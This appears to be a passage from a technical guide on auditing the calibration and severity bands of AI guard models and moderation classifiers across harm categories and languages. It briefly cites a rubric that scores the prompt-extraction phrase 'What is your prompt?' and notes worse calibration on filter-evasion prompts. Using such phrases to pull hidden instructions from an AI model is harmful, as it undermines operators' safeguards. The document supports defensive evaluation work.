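At those rates, 100,000 items contain 5,930 cases of sexual content and 50 of self-harm. If 36% of violations are rated medium, as in the earlier example, and 30% of the items rated medium are violations, the medium band for self-harm holds 18 violations and 42 harmless items. Even if the auditor labels all 60, the interval runs from 20% to 43%. Under the same assumptions, collecting 160 medium-rated items would take about 267,000 items of traffic for self-harm and about 2,200 for sexual content.

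The auditor can't add self-harm examples from a benchmark to the cell, because that would raise the rate the audit is meant to measure. The auditor can instead pool several months of traffic, if nothing has changed in the meantime, or merge the low and medium bands, which gives a less specific answer. If nearly all of a guard model's scores are close to 0 or 1, the middle bands will be nearly empty even in common categories.

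The negligible band is harder to check. If 160 labelled items contain no violations, the true rate could still be almost 2%, which is nearly 40 times the base rate for self-harm. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 labelled items with no violations. In a rare category, auditors can therefore learn something useful about the high band from a sample of ordinary size, but very little about the violations the classifier misses.

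### Expected calibration error

Most studies report calibration as a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

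Here *M* is the number of bins, |*B*ₘ| is the number of predictions in bin *m*, and *N* is the total number of predictions. For harm bands, the auditor can use each band as a bin, replacing confidence with the band's average score and accuracy with its observed rate.

In the earlier example at a 2% base rate, the gaps are 1.8 points in the negligible band, 25 in low, 26 in medium and 5 in high. Because 90% of the items are negligible, the ECE is only 4 points, which looks excellent despite the 26-point gap in the medium band.

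The standard version can hide even more because it groups verdicts by the classifier's confidence in them, whether they are "safe" or "unsafe". Suppose a bin contains 1,000 verdicts, each with 95% confidence. Of the 900 "safe" verdicts, 99% are right, but of the 100 "unsafe" verdicts, only 60% are. Overall accuracy is 95.1%, so the bin looks well calibrated even though 40% of its "unsafe" verdicts are wrong.

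An average across categories can hide errors in the same way. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of two equally large categories, one with no calibration error and one with an error of 0.14. The average is 0.07, which most people would consider very good. If the auditor pools the categories before calculating the gaps, the errors can cancel out. For example, if the average score is 0.5 in both categories and the observed rates are 30% and 70%, the pooled gap is zero.

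Calculating ECE separately for each category helps, but small samples inflate it. A perfectly calibrated bin of 50 items with a true rate of 50% will show a gap of about 5.6 points on average, by chance. With 500 items, the gap is 1.8 points. Rare categories will therefore tend to look worse calibrated than common ones even when they aren't. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) adds that ECE depends on the number of bins, and that a model that is always highly confident can get a misleadingly low ECE when most of its answers are right.

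Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, shows that a single ECE figure is of little use for judging a moderator. Hu tested general-purpose language models on seven safety benchmarks, with about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE (0.127) but missed the most harmful items (54%). Its ECE ranged from 0.039 to 0.446 across benchmarks. Different base rates can't explain that range, since every benchmark was half harmful.

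Hu also splits ECE by true label. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. These figures are easy to misread because even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show a calibration gap on harmful items alone. They mainly reflect the model flagging almost everything, including 85% of harmless content.

### Ranking measures and OpenAI's figures by category

Vendors more often publish ranking measures such as AUPRC, which don't test calibration. Another ranking measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. Suppose that in one category all violations score 0.2 and all harmless items 0.1, while in another all violations score 0.9 and all harmless items 0.6. Both categories have a perfect AUROC of 1. If medium starts at 0.4, no violations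 in the first category are rated medium or higher, but all harmless items in the second are.

Of the 13 categories for which OpenAI reports an AUPRC, six are broad and the other seven are narrower versions:

| Broad category | AUPRC | Narrower category | AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening | 0.711 |
| Illicit | 0.747 | Violent | 0.725 |
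| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent | 0.826 |
| | | Instructions | 0.673 |
| Sexual | 0.950 | Minors | 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic | 0.822 |

Every narrower category has a lower AUPRC than its broad one. Narrower categories presumably have fewer violations, and random scores would get an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of violations in the test set, so a lower AUPRC doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is bad at threats. OpenAI doesn't give the number of violations per category, so there is no way to correct for this.

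OpenAI published the document in June 2026, but the model and the evaluations date from September 2024. The document contains no calibration figures, so it doesn't help developers choose cut-points that make "medium" mean the same for harassment and self-harm.

### The first broad study of guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. The models answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the researchers used the probability of the chosen word as the confidence. They then tried three repairs that don't require retraining:

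- temperature scaling, which softens or sharpens all confidences by one factor;
- contextual calibration, which gives the model a blank input, measures which verdict it leans towards and corrects for that;
- batch calibration, which estimates the lean from a batch of unlabelled items.

The table gives average ECE in percent, before any repair and after whichever of the three worked best for that model.

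| Guard model | Prompts: before | Prompts: best repair | Responses: before | Responses: best repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 22.7 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 19.0 |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 18.9 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 18.3 |
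| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 (worse) |

The best averages were 14.4% on prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, from MD-Judge. Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. On the prompts whose confidences they plotted, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The two Aegis models and MD-Judge, however, were not overconfident.

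The repairs achieved little, and no model's average fell below 10% even when the best repair was chosen after the results were known. Contextual calibration was usually the best for prompts and temperature scaling for responses. The test put temperature scaling at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers tuned it on one benchmark and applied it to all the others. It worked better when they tuned it on 100 examples from the same source as the test items.

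ECE also varied widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. WildGuard's ECE on prompts was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. This is probably partly because SimpleSafetyTests contains only harmful prompts, while 69% of the OpenAI prompts are safe. A model that confidently calls everything unsafe would look perfectly calibrated on SimpleSafetyTests. Contextual calibration seems to have pushed WildGuard towards calling everything unsafe, because its ECE fell to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests and rose to 58.7% on the OpenAI prompts.

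Calibration was generally worse on prompts designed to get around safety filters. It also depended on which chat model wrote the response. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on responses from Qwen and 37.3% on those from Koala. Each group had only about 60 responses, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. A developer who switches to a new chat model should therefore repeat the audit, even if the classifier stays the same.

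The study has two large gaps for anyone who relies on bands. It measured calibration of a safe-or-unsafe verdict for each dataset, not for each harm category. It also left out commercial services, whose bands developers use most often, on the grounds that their scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

### Calibration in 2026

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports better figures for LLaDA-Guard, a new kind of guard model. The model estimates how likely the text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, then compares the two, instead of predicting the word "safe" or "unsafe". It does this with a masked-diffusion model, a language model trained to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text.

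| Guard model | Average ECE | Average AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.0875 | 0.927 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0951 | 0.873 |
| WildGuard | 0.1091 | 0.927 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.1384 | 0.941 |

Of these four models, Qwen3Guard is the best at ranking violations above harmless items but the worst calibrated, so a developer who chose by AUPRC would get the least reliable confidence scores. LLaDA-Guard's lead in calibration doesn't hold on every dataset. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, its ECE was 0.160, compared with 0.071 for Llama Guard 3.

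ECE figures are only safe to compare within one study, so the difference between 8.75% and the 14.4% from 2024 can't be taken as two years of progress. WildGuard appears in both studies, and its ECE on OpenAI's moderation dataset was 33.8% in one and 20.6% in the other. The two teams probably differed in their prompts, their bins or how they calculated confidence.

Purpose-built guards seem to be better calibrated than general-purpose models. Hu found an average ECE of about 0.13 for four guards, excluding benchmarks that overlapped with their training data, and 0.205 for six general-purpose models.

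### Evidence by harm category

No published study seems to report a safety classifier's calibration separately for each harm category. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), on safety monitors for language models, gives expected calibration error (ECE) overall but only accuracy by harm subcategory. OpenAI's moderation dataset has labels for eight categories, so researchers could calculate calibration for each, but it contains only 522 harmful prompts, or about 65 per category if evenly divided.

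The most useful figures by category come from Ovalle and colleagues, who applied the same cut-off to every category and set it so that their model flagged at most 5% of safe requests overall. Counting only the score for the request's own category, the model caught 59% of the 157 harmful requests about chemical weapons and 87% of the 112 about privacy. The 95% intervals are roughly 51–67% and 79–92%, so the difference is well beyond chance. These figures are sensitivities, not observed rates, and the researchers recommend choosing cut-offs on a labelled sample of one's own conversations. But if a vendor started "medium" at that same score in every category, a developer who blocked medium and above would let through 41% of the harmful chemical weapons requests and 13% of the privacy ones.

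## Checking severity levels across harm categories

The only standards for checking a severity level are a written rubric, which describes what belongs at each level, and people's judgement of how bad the content is. Doctors can check a medical risk score against what later happens to their patients, but no later event can show that a text was a 4 rather than a 6 on Microsoft's scale.

An auditor can relabel items against the rubric to check whether the classifier applies it correctly, but this won't show whether the rubric itself gives a mild harm in one category the same rating as a grave harm in another.

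### Why confidence can't stand in for severity

In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier's confidence that a text is unsafe can be used to measure how harmful the text is. They used responses that people had sorted into four levels of harm. For the guard models Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, the average probability of "unsafe" didn't rise steadily with the level. Llama Guard 3 averaged above 0.9 at every level, which leaves little room to separate mild harm from extreme harm. MD-Judge gave a probability of 0.26 to a response that quoted a white supremacist slogan and praised its power (level 4), but 0.45 to general remarks about altering images to remove logos (level 2).

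The team also looked at 279 queries that each had several responses of different severity. Ranking each query's responses by the guard model's confidence gave the wrong severity order for 56 queries with Llama Guard 3, 70 with MD-Judge and 80 with BingoGuard, the team's own model. BingoGuard's average confidence still rose with severity.

BingoGuard did much better when asked for the level directly. Its F1 was 78.4, while GPT-4o scored 54.3 when given five worked examples. F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and 100 is perfect.

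### Two rubrics for severity

BingoGuard's rubrics cover 11 topics, each with a safe level 0 and four harmful levels. Yin and colleagues drew partly on Microsoft's guidelines and wrote every rubric from the same seven dimensions:

- intention: educational or malicious;
- content: discussion, instructions or endorsement;
- impact: on one person or on a group;
- context: harmful in any context or only in some;
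- subjectivity: facts or opinions;
- attitude: warning against the harm, neutral or supportive;
- graphic detail: present or absent.

In the privacy category, an educational discussion of data breaches is level 1 and a general account of hacking methods is level 2. Real identity numbers are level 3, and real government or commercial secrets are level 4.

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li et al., 2026) uses five tiers (benign, low, moderate, high and extreme) in seven categories. Its rubrics rely on how clear the intent is, how complete the action is and how far the harm reaches. The guard model, also called FlexGuard, scores each text from 0 to 100, with about 20 points per tier. For violence in a response, the rubric's suggested scores are 25 to 30 for an angry outburst, 45 to 50 for an incomplete threat and 90 to 100 for a step-by-step plan for a knife attack.

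### Whether shared dimensions make levels comparable

Shared dimensions give BingoGuard's severity levels something in common across topics. In nearly every topic, detailed instructions rank above general discussion, and the impact dimension is meant to rank an attack on many people above an assault on one person.

But most of the dimensions measure how close a text comes to the worst content possible in its topic, and that content is far more harmful in some topics than in others. BingoGuard describes level 4 in every topic as an "extreme risk of harm to users". That level includes detailed instructions for nuclear weapons in the weapons topic and song lyrics quoted without a source in the intellectual property topic. FlexGuard's rubric has the same weakness. It treats "What is your prompt?" as an attempt to steal a chatbot's hidden instructions and gives it 95 to 100 points, at least as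 many as the knife attack.

Some severity levels seem to be in the wrong order when compared across categories. Most people would probably rate detailed instructions for getting an illegal weapon as more severe than a text that endorses a conspiracy theory, but BingoGuard's rubrics put the instructions at level 3 and the conspiracy text at level 4 for misinformation.

Severity levels can be compared directly where topics overlap, because the same text gets a level from each rubric. BingoGuard's hate rubric puts racial slurs meant to hurt at level 3, but its profanity rubric puts insults that target an identity group at level 4. The insult and its targets are the same, so the difference comes from how each rubric defines its levels.

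FlexGuard's labelling rules give a text the highest score it gets in any category, which only works if levels are comparable across categories. Neither team reports asking people to compare texts from different topics, so the shared dimensions make the levels look more alike than anyone has shown them to be. Ding and colleagues do warn that their tiers aren't universal standards.

### How closely people and models follow the rubrics

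Yin and colleagues had at least three people label each of 200 responses. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.67 in the version that counts small disagreements less than large ones. That is respectable for a scale of four or five levels, but the labellers may have known the rubrics unusually well, because the appendix describes them as five of the paper's authors. The main text instead mentions six independent annotators.

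The figure also pools all topics. BingoGuard's test set has 988 responses, an average of about 22 for each combination of topic and level, but only eight are in the profanity topic. An auditor therefore can't use the figure to find out whether people apply level 3 as consistently to profanity as to weapons.

Ding and colleagues compared three language models with human labellers on 1,000 items. The best model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, matched the human labels on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, while GPT-5 matched them on little more than half of each. The rank correlation between Doubao's scores and the human tiers was stronger, at 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses. This can happen when a model usually ranks items correctly but often puts them in a neighbouring tier. That may be good enough for sorting a review queue, but a one-tier error across the blocking threshold changes whether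 an item is blocked.

The labellers of FlexBench, a test set of 4,000 items, started from a tier and an explanation suggested by a language model. This raised their speed from about 25 items an hour to 90, but it probably also pulled their answers towards the model's.

FlexBench tests models as the line between allowed and blocked content moves from one severity tier to another. The strict rule allows only benign content, the moderate rule also allows low, and the loose rule also allows moderate. The researchers chose a new cut-off for each rule for the guard models below, but gave GPT-5 written instructions instead.

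| Model | Prompts: strict | Moderate | Loose | Responses: strict | Moderate | Loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |

These F1 scores fall from the strict rule to the loose one for three of the four models on prompts, but on responses three of the four score lowest under the strict rule. Ding and colleagues see these changes as a sign that existing moderators are brittle.

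Part of the fall on prompts is a base-rate effect, though. Half of the test items count as violations under the strict rule, 37.5% under the moderate one and 25% under the loose one. A classifier that caught 85% of violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the other items under every rule would get F1 scores of 85, 81 and 74.

Some of the other scores are also suspect. On responses, WildGuard scored 66.7 under the strict rule and 54.5 under the moderate one, exactly what a model that flagged everything would score. Its cut-offs had probably dropped so low that it flagged everything. GPT-5's scores on prompts are also a poor test of whether it can follow different rules, because the instructions printed for strict and moderate are the same. An auditor would learn more from the sensitivity and false-positive rate at each cut-off for each category.

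### Separating the text from the rater

If one labeller gives a text a 2 and another gives it a 3, the second may just be more inclined to see harm. The many-facet Rasch model, which psychologists also use for exam marking, estimates each rater's tendency and removes it from the result. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied it to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They had 11,143 people in the United States answer ten questions rather than give one overall level. The questions included whether a comment insults a group and whether it calls for violence against one.

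The model predicts how likely a rater is to choose one answer, *k*, rather than the answer just below it:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{answer } k)}{P(\text{answer } k-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

- *θ* is how hateful the comment is. This is the number the researchers want.
- *δ* is the difficulty of the question. A comment has to be more hateful to get a yes for "calls for genocide" than for "is insulting".
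- *α* is how reluctant the rater is to give a more hateful answer. Researchers call this the rater's "severity", which is confusing here, because a rater with high "severity" is *less* ready to flag.
- *τ*ₖ is the extra step needed to get from answer *k* − 1 to answer *k*, for example from "agree" to "strongly agree".

Suppose a comment has a *θ* of 1 and there are two yes-or-no questions, one about insults (*δ* = 0) and one about violence (*δ* = 2). Each question has only one step, so *τ* can be set to 0. For a rater with *α* = −1, the log-odds of a yes on the insult question are 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. The odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 88%.

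| Rater | Yes to "insulting" | Yes to "calls for violence" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick to flag (*α* = −1) | 88% | 50% |
| Average (*α* = 0) | 73% | 27% |
| Reluctant (*α* = 1) | 50% | 12% |

All three raters are judging the same comment. If the quick rater says yes to both questions and the reluctant one says no to both, the model doesn't treat that as an error by either. Kennedy and colleagues point out that raters therefore don't have to agree, as long as each is consistent.

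To estimate the raters' leanings, the researchers needed different people to rate some of the same comments, so six of each person's 26 comments came from a shared reference set. An auditor can do the same by including a few shared texts in every labeller's batch.

The resulting scores had a reliability of 94%, which the researchers take to mean that the scale can separate five or six levels of hatefulness. They had theorized eight, from supportive speech to calls for genocide, but the data didn't quite support that many, even with ten questions per comment and thousands of raters.

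Auditors can also compare a vendor's scores with a scale like this. The toxicity score from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the Perspective API, had a correlation of 0.66 with the hate speech score. The researchers' best model, trained on the same corpus, reached 0.84.

The Rasch model doesn't make categories comparable, however. Its predictions depend only on the difference between *θ* and *δ*, so adding 5 to the *θ* of every harassment text and the *δ* of every harassment question would leave them unchanged. If separate sets of questions produce the hate and harassment scales, a 2 on one has no fixed relation to a 2 on the other. The scales need a link, such as a question that applies equally to both ("How much damage would this do to the people it targets?").

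### Language models as severity raters

Human labelling is slow, so auditors may want language models to rate severity. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used the hate speech corpus to test how well nine models do this, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values from human ratings, then placed each model on the same scale.

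All nine models were quicker to flag than the median human, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.4 was closest to people, with an *α* of −0.18, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest away, at −1.27. The gap of 1.09 means that Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's.

An auditor could correct for a constant leaning by subtracting it, but the models' leanings varied with the question. When asked whether a comment was hate speech overall, every model was quicker to say yes than its general leaning would predict. On dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models were mostly more reluctant than predicted. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of both humans and models saw a call for violence, but 75% of humans and only one of the nine models considered it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read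 the severe questions more literally, while treating almost any negative remark near a mention of a targeted group as hate speech.

The answer options for the most severe questions also worked poorly for the models. On a working scale, each step up should require a more hateful comment than the step before, so the *τ* values should rise. When they don't, the steps are disordered, and at least one answer is never the most likely choice.

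Suppose a rater can answer disagree, neutral or agree, and *θ* − *δ* − *α* is 0 for the comment. If the two steps are at −1 and 1, the rater chooses neutral 58% of the time and each of the other answers 21%. If the steps are at 1 and −1, neutral falls to 16% and the other two rise to 42% each. With the steps in that order, neutral is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment is. If "medium" behaved like this on a severity scale, it would be of little use as a separate level.

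The models' steps had no overall order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Yet the models agreed fairly well on dehumanisation (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72) and violence (0.76), though less on genocide (0.55). Good agreement therefore doesn't prove that the levels work, because raters can all skip the same level. Human raters also had trouble with these three questions, and the final human scale reduces them all to yes or no.

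Comparing rankings, a common check, would have missed most of this. When Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the models' ratings alone, its ranking of the comments had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking. But the severe questions were much further apart on the models' scale than on the human one. An auditor could probably use either scale to decide which of two comments is worse, but the choice of scale matters for deciding where "high" begins.

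Two further tests looked at influences that shouldn't matter:

- The order of the questions. When the researchers put genocide first instead of last, most models became more reluctant to flag. The effect was clear only for the four least capable models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half.
- The group a comment targets. The researchers compared nine models on 14 groups, and 82 of the 126 differences were statistically significant. Every model was quicker to flag comments about Muslims than the human scale predicted, and most were more reluctant with comments about gay people.

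The 82 differences are far more than chance would produce, but with almost 6,000 comments even small ones can be statistically significant. They are also differences from the human raters, who may have been biased themselves. If people underrated hostility towards Muslims, a fair model would appear to flag it too readily.

Sachdeva and Boudol then rated the 70 reference comments with 33 models and found that more capable models tend to flag less readily. The correlation between this tendency and a general index of capability was 0.52, so capability accounts for about a quarter of the variation. An auditor who replaces an old model with a more capable one may therefore see severity ratings fall even if the content is the same. All of this evidence concerns hate speech, almost entirely in English, and the same tendencies may not hold for self-harm or weapons.

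### Putting unlike harms on one scale

An auditor can ask people whether content rated medium for hate is as bad as content rated medium for harassment. They will consider a wider range of factors than most rubrics allow for. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, interviewed 52 people, 40 of them experts in fields such as content moderation and mental health, and had them sort cards describing online harms. They identified four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that affect severity: perspectives, intent, agency, experience, scale, urgency, vulnerability and sphere.

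Intent and scale have close counterparts among BingoGuard's seven dimensions, but vulnerability and urgency don't. Those last two are hard for a classifier to judge, because a text often doesn't indicate who will read it or how soon someone might act on it. The framework is qualitative, so an auditor can use it to write better questions but not to place two harms on a numerical scale.

Paired comparison can. People see two texts from different categories and choose the worse one. The usual way to analyse the choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each kind of text a severity *s* and assumes that

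$$\log\frac{P(\text{A is worse})}{P(\text{B is worse})} = s_A - s_B$$

This is much like the Rasch model, with the second text taking the place of the question. Suppose people judge medium hate worse than medium harassment in 70% of pairs, and high harassment worse than medium hate in 60%. The natural logarithms of the odds, 70 to 30 and 60 to 40, give gaps of 0.85 and 0.41. If medium harassment is set at 0, medium hate is at 0.85 and high harassment at about 1.25. Medium hate is then closer to high harassment than to medium harassment, so a developer who blocks "medium and above" in both categories is stricter about harassment.

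The auditor can also test a prediction of the model. The odds multiply, so people should choose high harassment over medium harassment at odds of 3.5 to 1, or in 78% of pairs. If they choose it in only 60%, a single scale doesn't fit their judgements. They may be weighing different things when they compare across categories than within one.

Paired comparisons require fairly few judgements. About 50 are enough to tell a 70–30 split from an even one with 80% power, and about 200 are enough for a 60–40 split. Each judgement should come from a different person and use a different pair of texts, since 50 opinions about one pair are weak evidence about the levels as a whole.

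However, the gaps measure how consistently people judge one text worse than another, not how much worse it is. Almost everyone would say that stealing $110 is worse than stealing $100, so the model would put the two thefts far apart. If everyone makes the same choice, as they might between a death threat and spam, the estimated gap is infinite. The auditor then needs texts of intermediate severity to connect the two.

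Researchers can measure how severe people think a harm is by asking for a number. In the US National Survey of Crime Severity of 1977, people rated crimes against a bicycle theft that counted as 10, so a crime that seemed twice as serious would get 20. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful content, showing each person a random half. People stated how much they would fine whoever posted the content and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers averaged the two answers into one severity value.

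In every country, severity grew roughly exponentially up the ranking. In the United States, each step up raised it by about 3%. Child exploitation imagery, the worst harm, came out almost 15 times as severe as engagement abuse (clickbait), the mildest. When the same people rated how upsetting each kind of content was on a five-point scale, the worst harm scored only 1.88 times as high as the mildest.

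Jiang and colleagues conclude that scales with a fixed top hide how much worse the worst harms are. That warning is fair for severity levels, since everything above the threshold for "high" gets the same label. But neither ratio means much by itself. The 1.88 depends on numbering the answers from 1 to 5, and would be about 2.5 if they ran from 0 to 4. The 15 depends on how the researchers adjusted the dollar answers. They set each person's lowest answer to 0 and highest to 550,000, which changes the ratios between answers. Answers of $100, $400 and $1,000 would become 0, 183,000 and 550,000, so the top harm would be 3 times the middle one instead of 2.5 times. The adjusted values therefore can't show how many spam posts are as bad as one exploitation image, although the paper suggests using them that way.

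The adjustment also removed any difference in how severely countries judge harm overall, leaving only how each country ranks the harms. These rankings differ a good deal. The table shows the median rank of the harms in five of the paper's nine topic groups, where 1 is the worst and 66 the mildest.

| Topic | Country that ranks it as most severe | Country that ranks it as least severe |
| --- | --- | --- |
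| Vulnerable groups, such as children | United States (5.5) | Egypt (18.5) |
| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | Egypt (15) | Turkey (42) |
| Sexual content | Egypt (21.5) | Vietnam (43.5) |
| Regulated goods, such as drugs | Vietnam (23) | Egypt (48.5) |
| Platform abuse and spam | Indonesia and Vietnam (56.5) | Egypt and Turkey (61.5) |

The gaps were even wider for individual harms. Sexualisation of minors and depictions of self-injury each differed by 45 places between the countries that ranked them highest and lowest. Countries agreed most about the worst and mildest harms and least about those in between, so "medium" is probably the rating least likely to mean the same thing across countries.

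Some of the disagreement in the middle is probably noise. Each harm got only about 100 ratings per country, and if neighbouring harms differ by 3%, a sampling error of 15% moves one of them about five places. Harms at the top or bottom also have less room to move. But on the US curve, 45 places correspond to nearly a fourfold difference in severity, which is probably too much for sampling error alone to explain.

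The researchers caution against letting ordinary users' views settle policy, because people may underrate harms they have never encountered. A developer can reasonably give more weight to experts on eating disorders or terrorism. But a developer who serves both Egypt and Vietnam and wants to rate sexual content and drug sales on one severity scale still has to decide whose ranking to use, or keep a separate scale for each country.

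## Testing whether bands hold across languages

A developer who blocks medium and above in both Thai and English usually wants equally harmful texts to get the same treatment. Comparing block rates won't show whether they do, because Thai users may write milder or harsher things than English users. But bands are easier to compare across languages than across harm categories, because an auditor can write the same threat in both languages and see which band each version gets.

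Psychologists and survey researchers have long had this problem with questionnaires they use in several countries. They test for measurement invariance, which here means that equally severe texts get the same distribution of ratings in every language. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, distinguish this from equal scores. Invariance could hold even if Thai traffic contained half as many high-rated texts as English traffic, provided that Thai users write half as many severe texts.

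### How severity becomes a band

The standard model for ordered answers, as Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, set it out, assumes a continuous response that thresholds cut into categories. For a classifier that rates severity, the response to a text is

$$y^* = \nu + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

- *η* is the true severity of the text.
- *λ*, the loading, is how strongly the rating responds to severity.
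- *ν*, the intercept, pushes every rating in the language up or down.
- *ε* is everything else that affects the rating, such as an odd choice of words. Its variance is called the unique variance.

The text is rated medium if *y*\* is above the medium threshold and no higher than the high threshold. For a probability band, *η* would be how clearly the text violates the policy.

If the service returns scores, the thresholds correspond to its cut-points. A vendor can use the same cut-points for every language and still fail the test, because the classifier may give the same threat a lower score in Thai. In that case, an auditor who sees only the bands would find that Thai texts have to be more harmful to reach each band.

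Suppose the low, medium and high bands start at 1, 2 and 3 in English, but medium starts at 1.5 in Thai. Let *ν* be 0, *λ* be 1 and the standard deviation of *ε* be 0.5. Texts with a true severity of 1.7 then get these ratings:

| Band | English | Thai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | 8% | 8% |
| Low | 64% | 26% |
| Medium | 27% | 65% |
| High | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Blocking ratings of medium and above removes 27% of these texts in English and 66% in Thai. Each percentage is a share of many different texts of equal severity, since a classifier normally gives the same text the same band every time.

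### What each step of the test allows

To fit this model, the auditor needs several ratings of each text, because a single band doesn't separate how severe the text is from how the classifier treats the language. The ratings could be the classifier's band plus human answers to several questions, like those Kennedy and colleagues used for hate speech. The auditor fits the model to both languages at once, then forces one more set of parameters to be equal across the two languages at each step and checks whether the fit gets noticeably worse.

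| Step | What has to be equal | What the auditor can then compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | The structure: the same ratings reflect the same single severity | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings | Relationships, such as how steeply user reports rise with severity |
| Scalar | The thresholds and intercepts | The average severity that the model estimates for each language |
| Strict | The unique variances | The ratings themselves, such as the share of texts rated medium |

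Equal thresholds matter most for bands, because a threshold is where a band starts. In an example from Tse and colleagues, two people from different groups have the same underlying response of 1.25, but they give different answers because the top category starts at 1.5 for one group and at 1 for the other. Under a blocking rule, that kind of difference determines whether a text is blocked or allowed.

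Only 42% of the 31 studies from 2017 and 2018 that Tse and colleagues reviewed included the last step. Skipping it doesn't distort comparisons of averages for continuous ratings, but it can for ordered ratings. Suppose English and Thai have the same thresholds, but the standard deviation of *ε* is 0.5 in English and 1 in Thai. The classifier then rates 2% of English texts with a severity of 1 as medium or above, and 16% of Thai texts with the same severity. Since most traffic is mild, the filter would block far more harmless texts in Thai than in English, only because the classifier is less precise in Thai. In Tse and colleagues' simulations where only the unique variances differed, ordinary comparisons of average ratings produced false positives up to 19.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

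They also show that two-category answers carry less information than answers with three or more, which is a good reason to log bands as well as blocking flags. If medium starts at 2 and the filter blocks 16% of Thai texts, the average response could be 1 with a standard deviation of 1, or 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If high starts at 3, 2.3% of texts would be rated high in the first case and 0.1% in the second, so the share rated high distinguishes the two.

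### The order of the steps and the starting model

Roger Millsap and Jenn Yun-Tein's 2004 procedure tests loadings before thresholds, usually with the intercepts fixed at zero. Other researchers start with the thresholds, and recent questionnaire studies use both orders. *Assessing evidence of measurement invariance of the Mental Health Inventory (MHI-5)* (2025) tests thresholds first. *AI literacy for self-regulated learning among pre-service teachers* (2026) tests loadings first and describes this as the order its software uses, not a universal rule.

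The choice of starting model is a bigger concern than the order of the steps. An underlying response has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst has to set them, and several choices fit the data equally well. Wu and Estabrook (2016), in *Identification of Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models of Different Levels of Invariance*, point out that these choices are harmless at first but can restrict the model once the analyst forces other parameters to be equal. Two analysts who made different choices can then reach different conclusions from the same data. Wu and Estabrook worked out conditions for each step that don't depend on the starting model.

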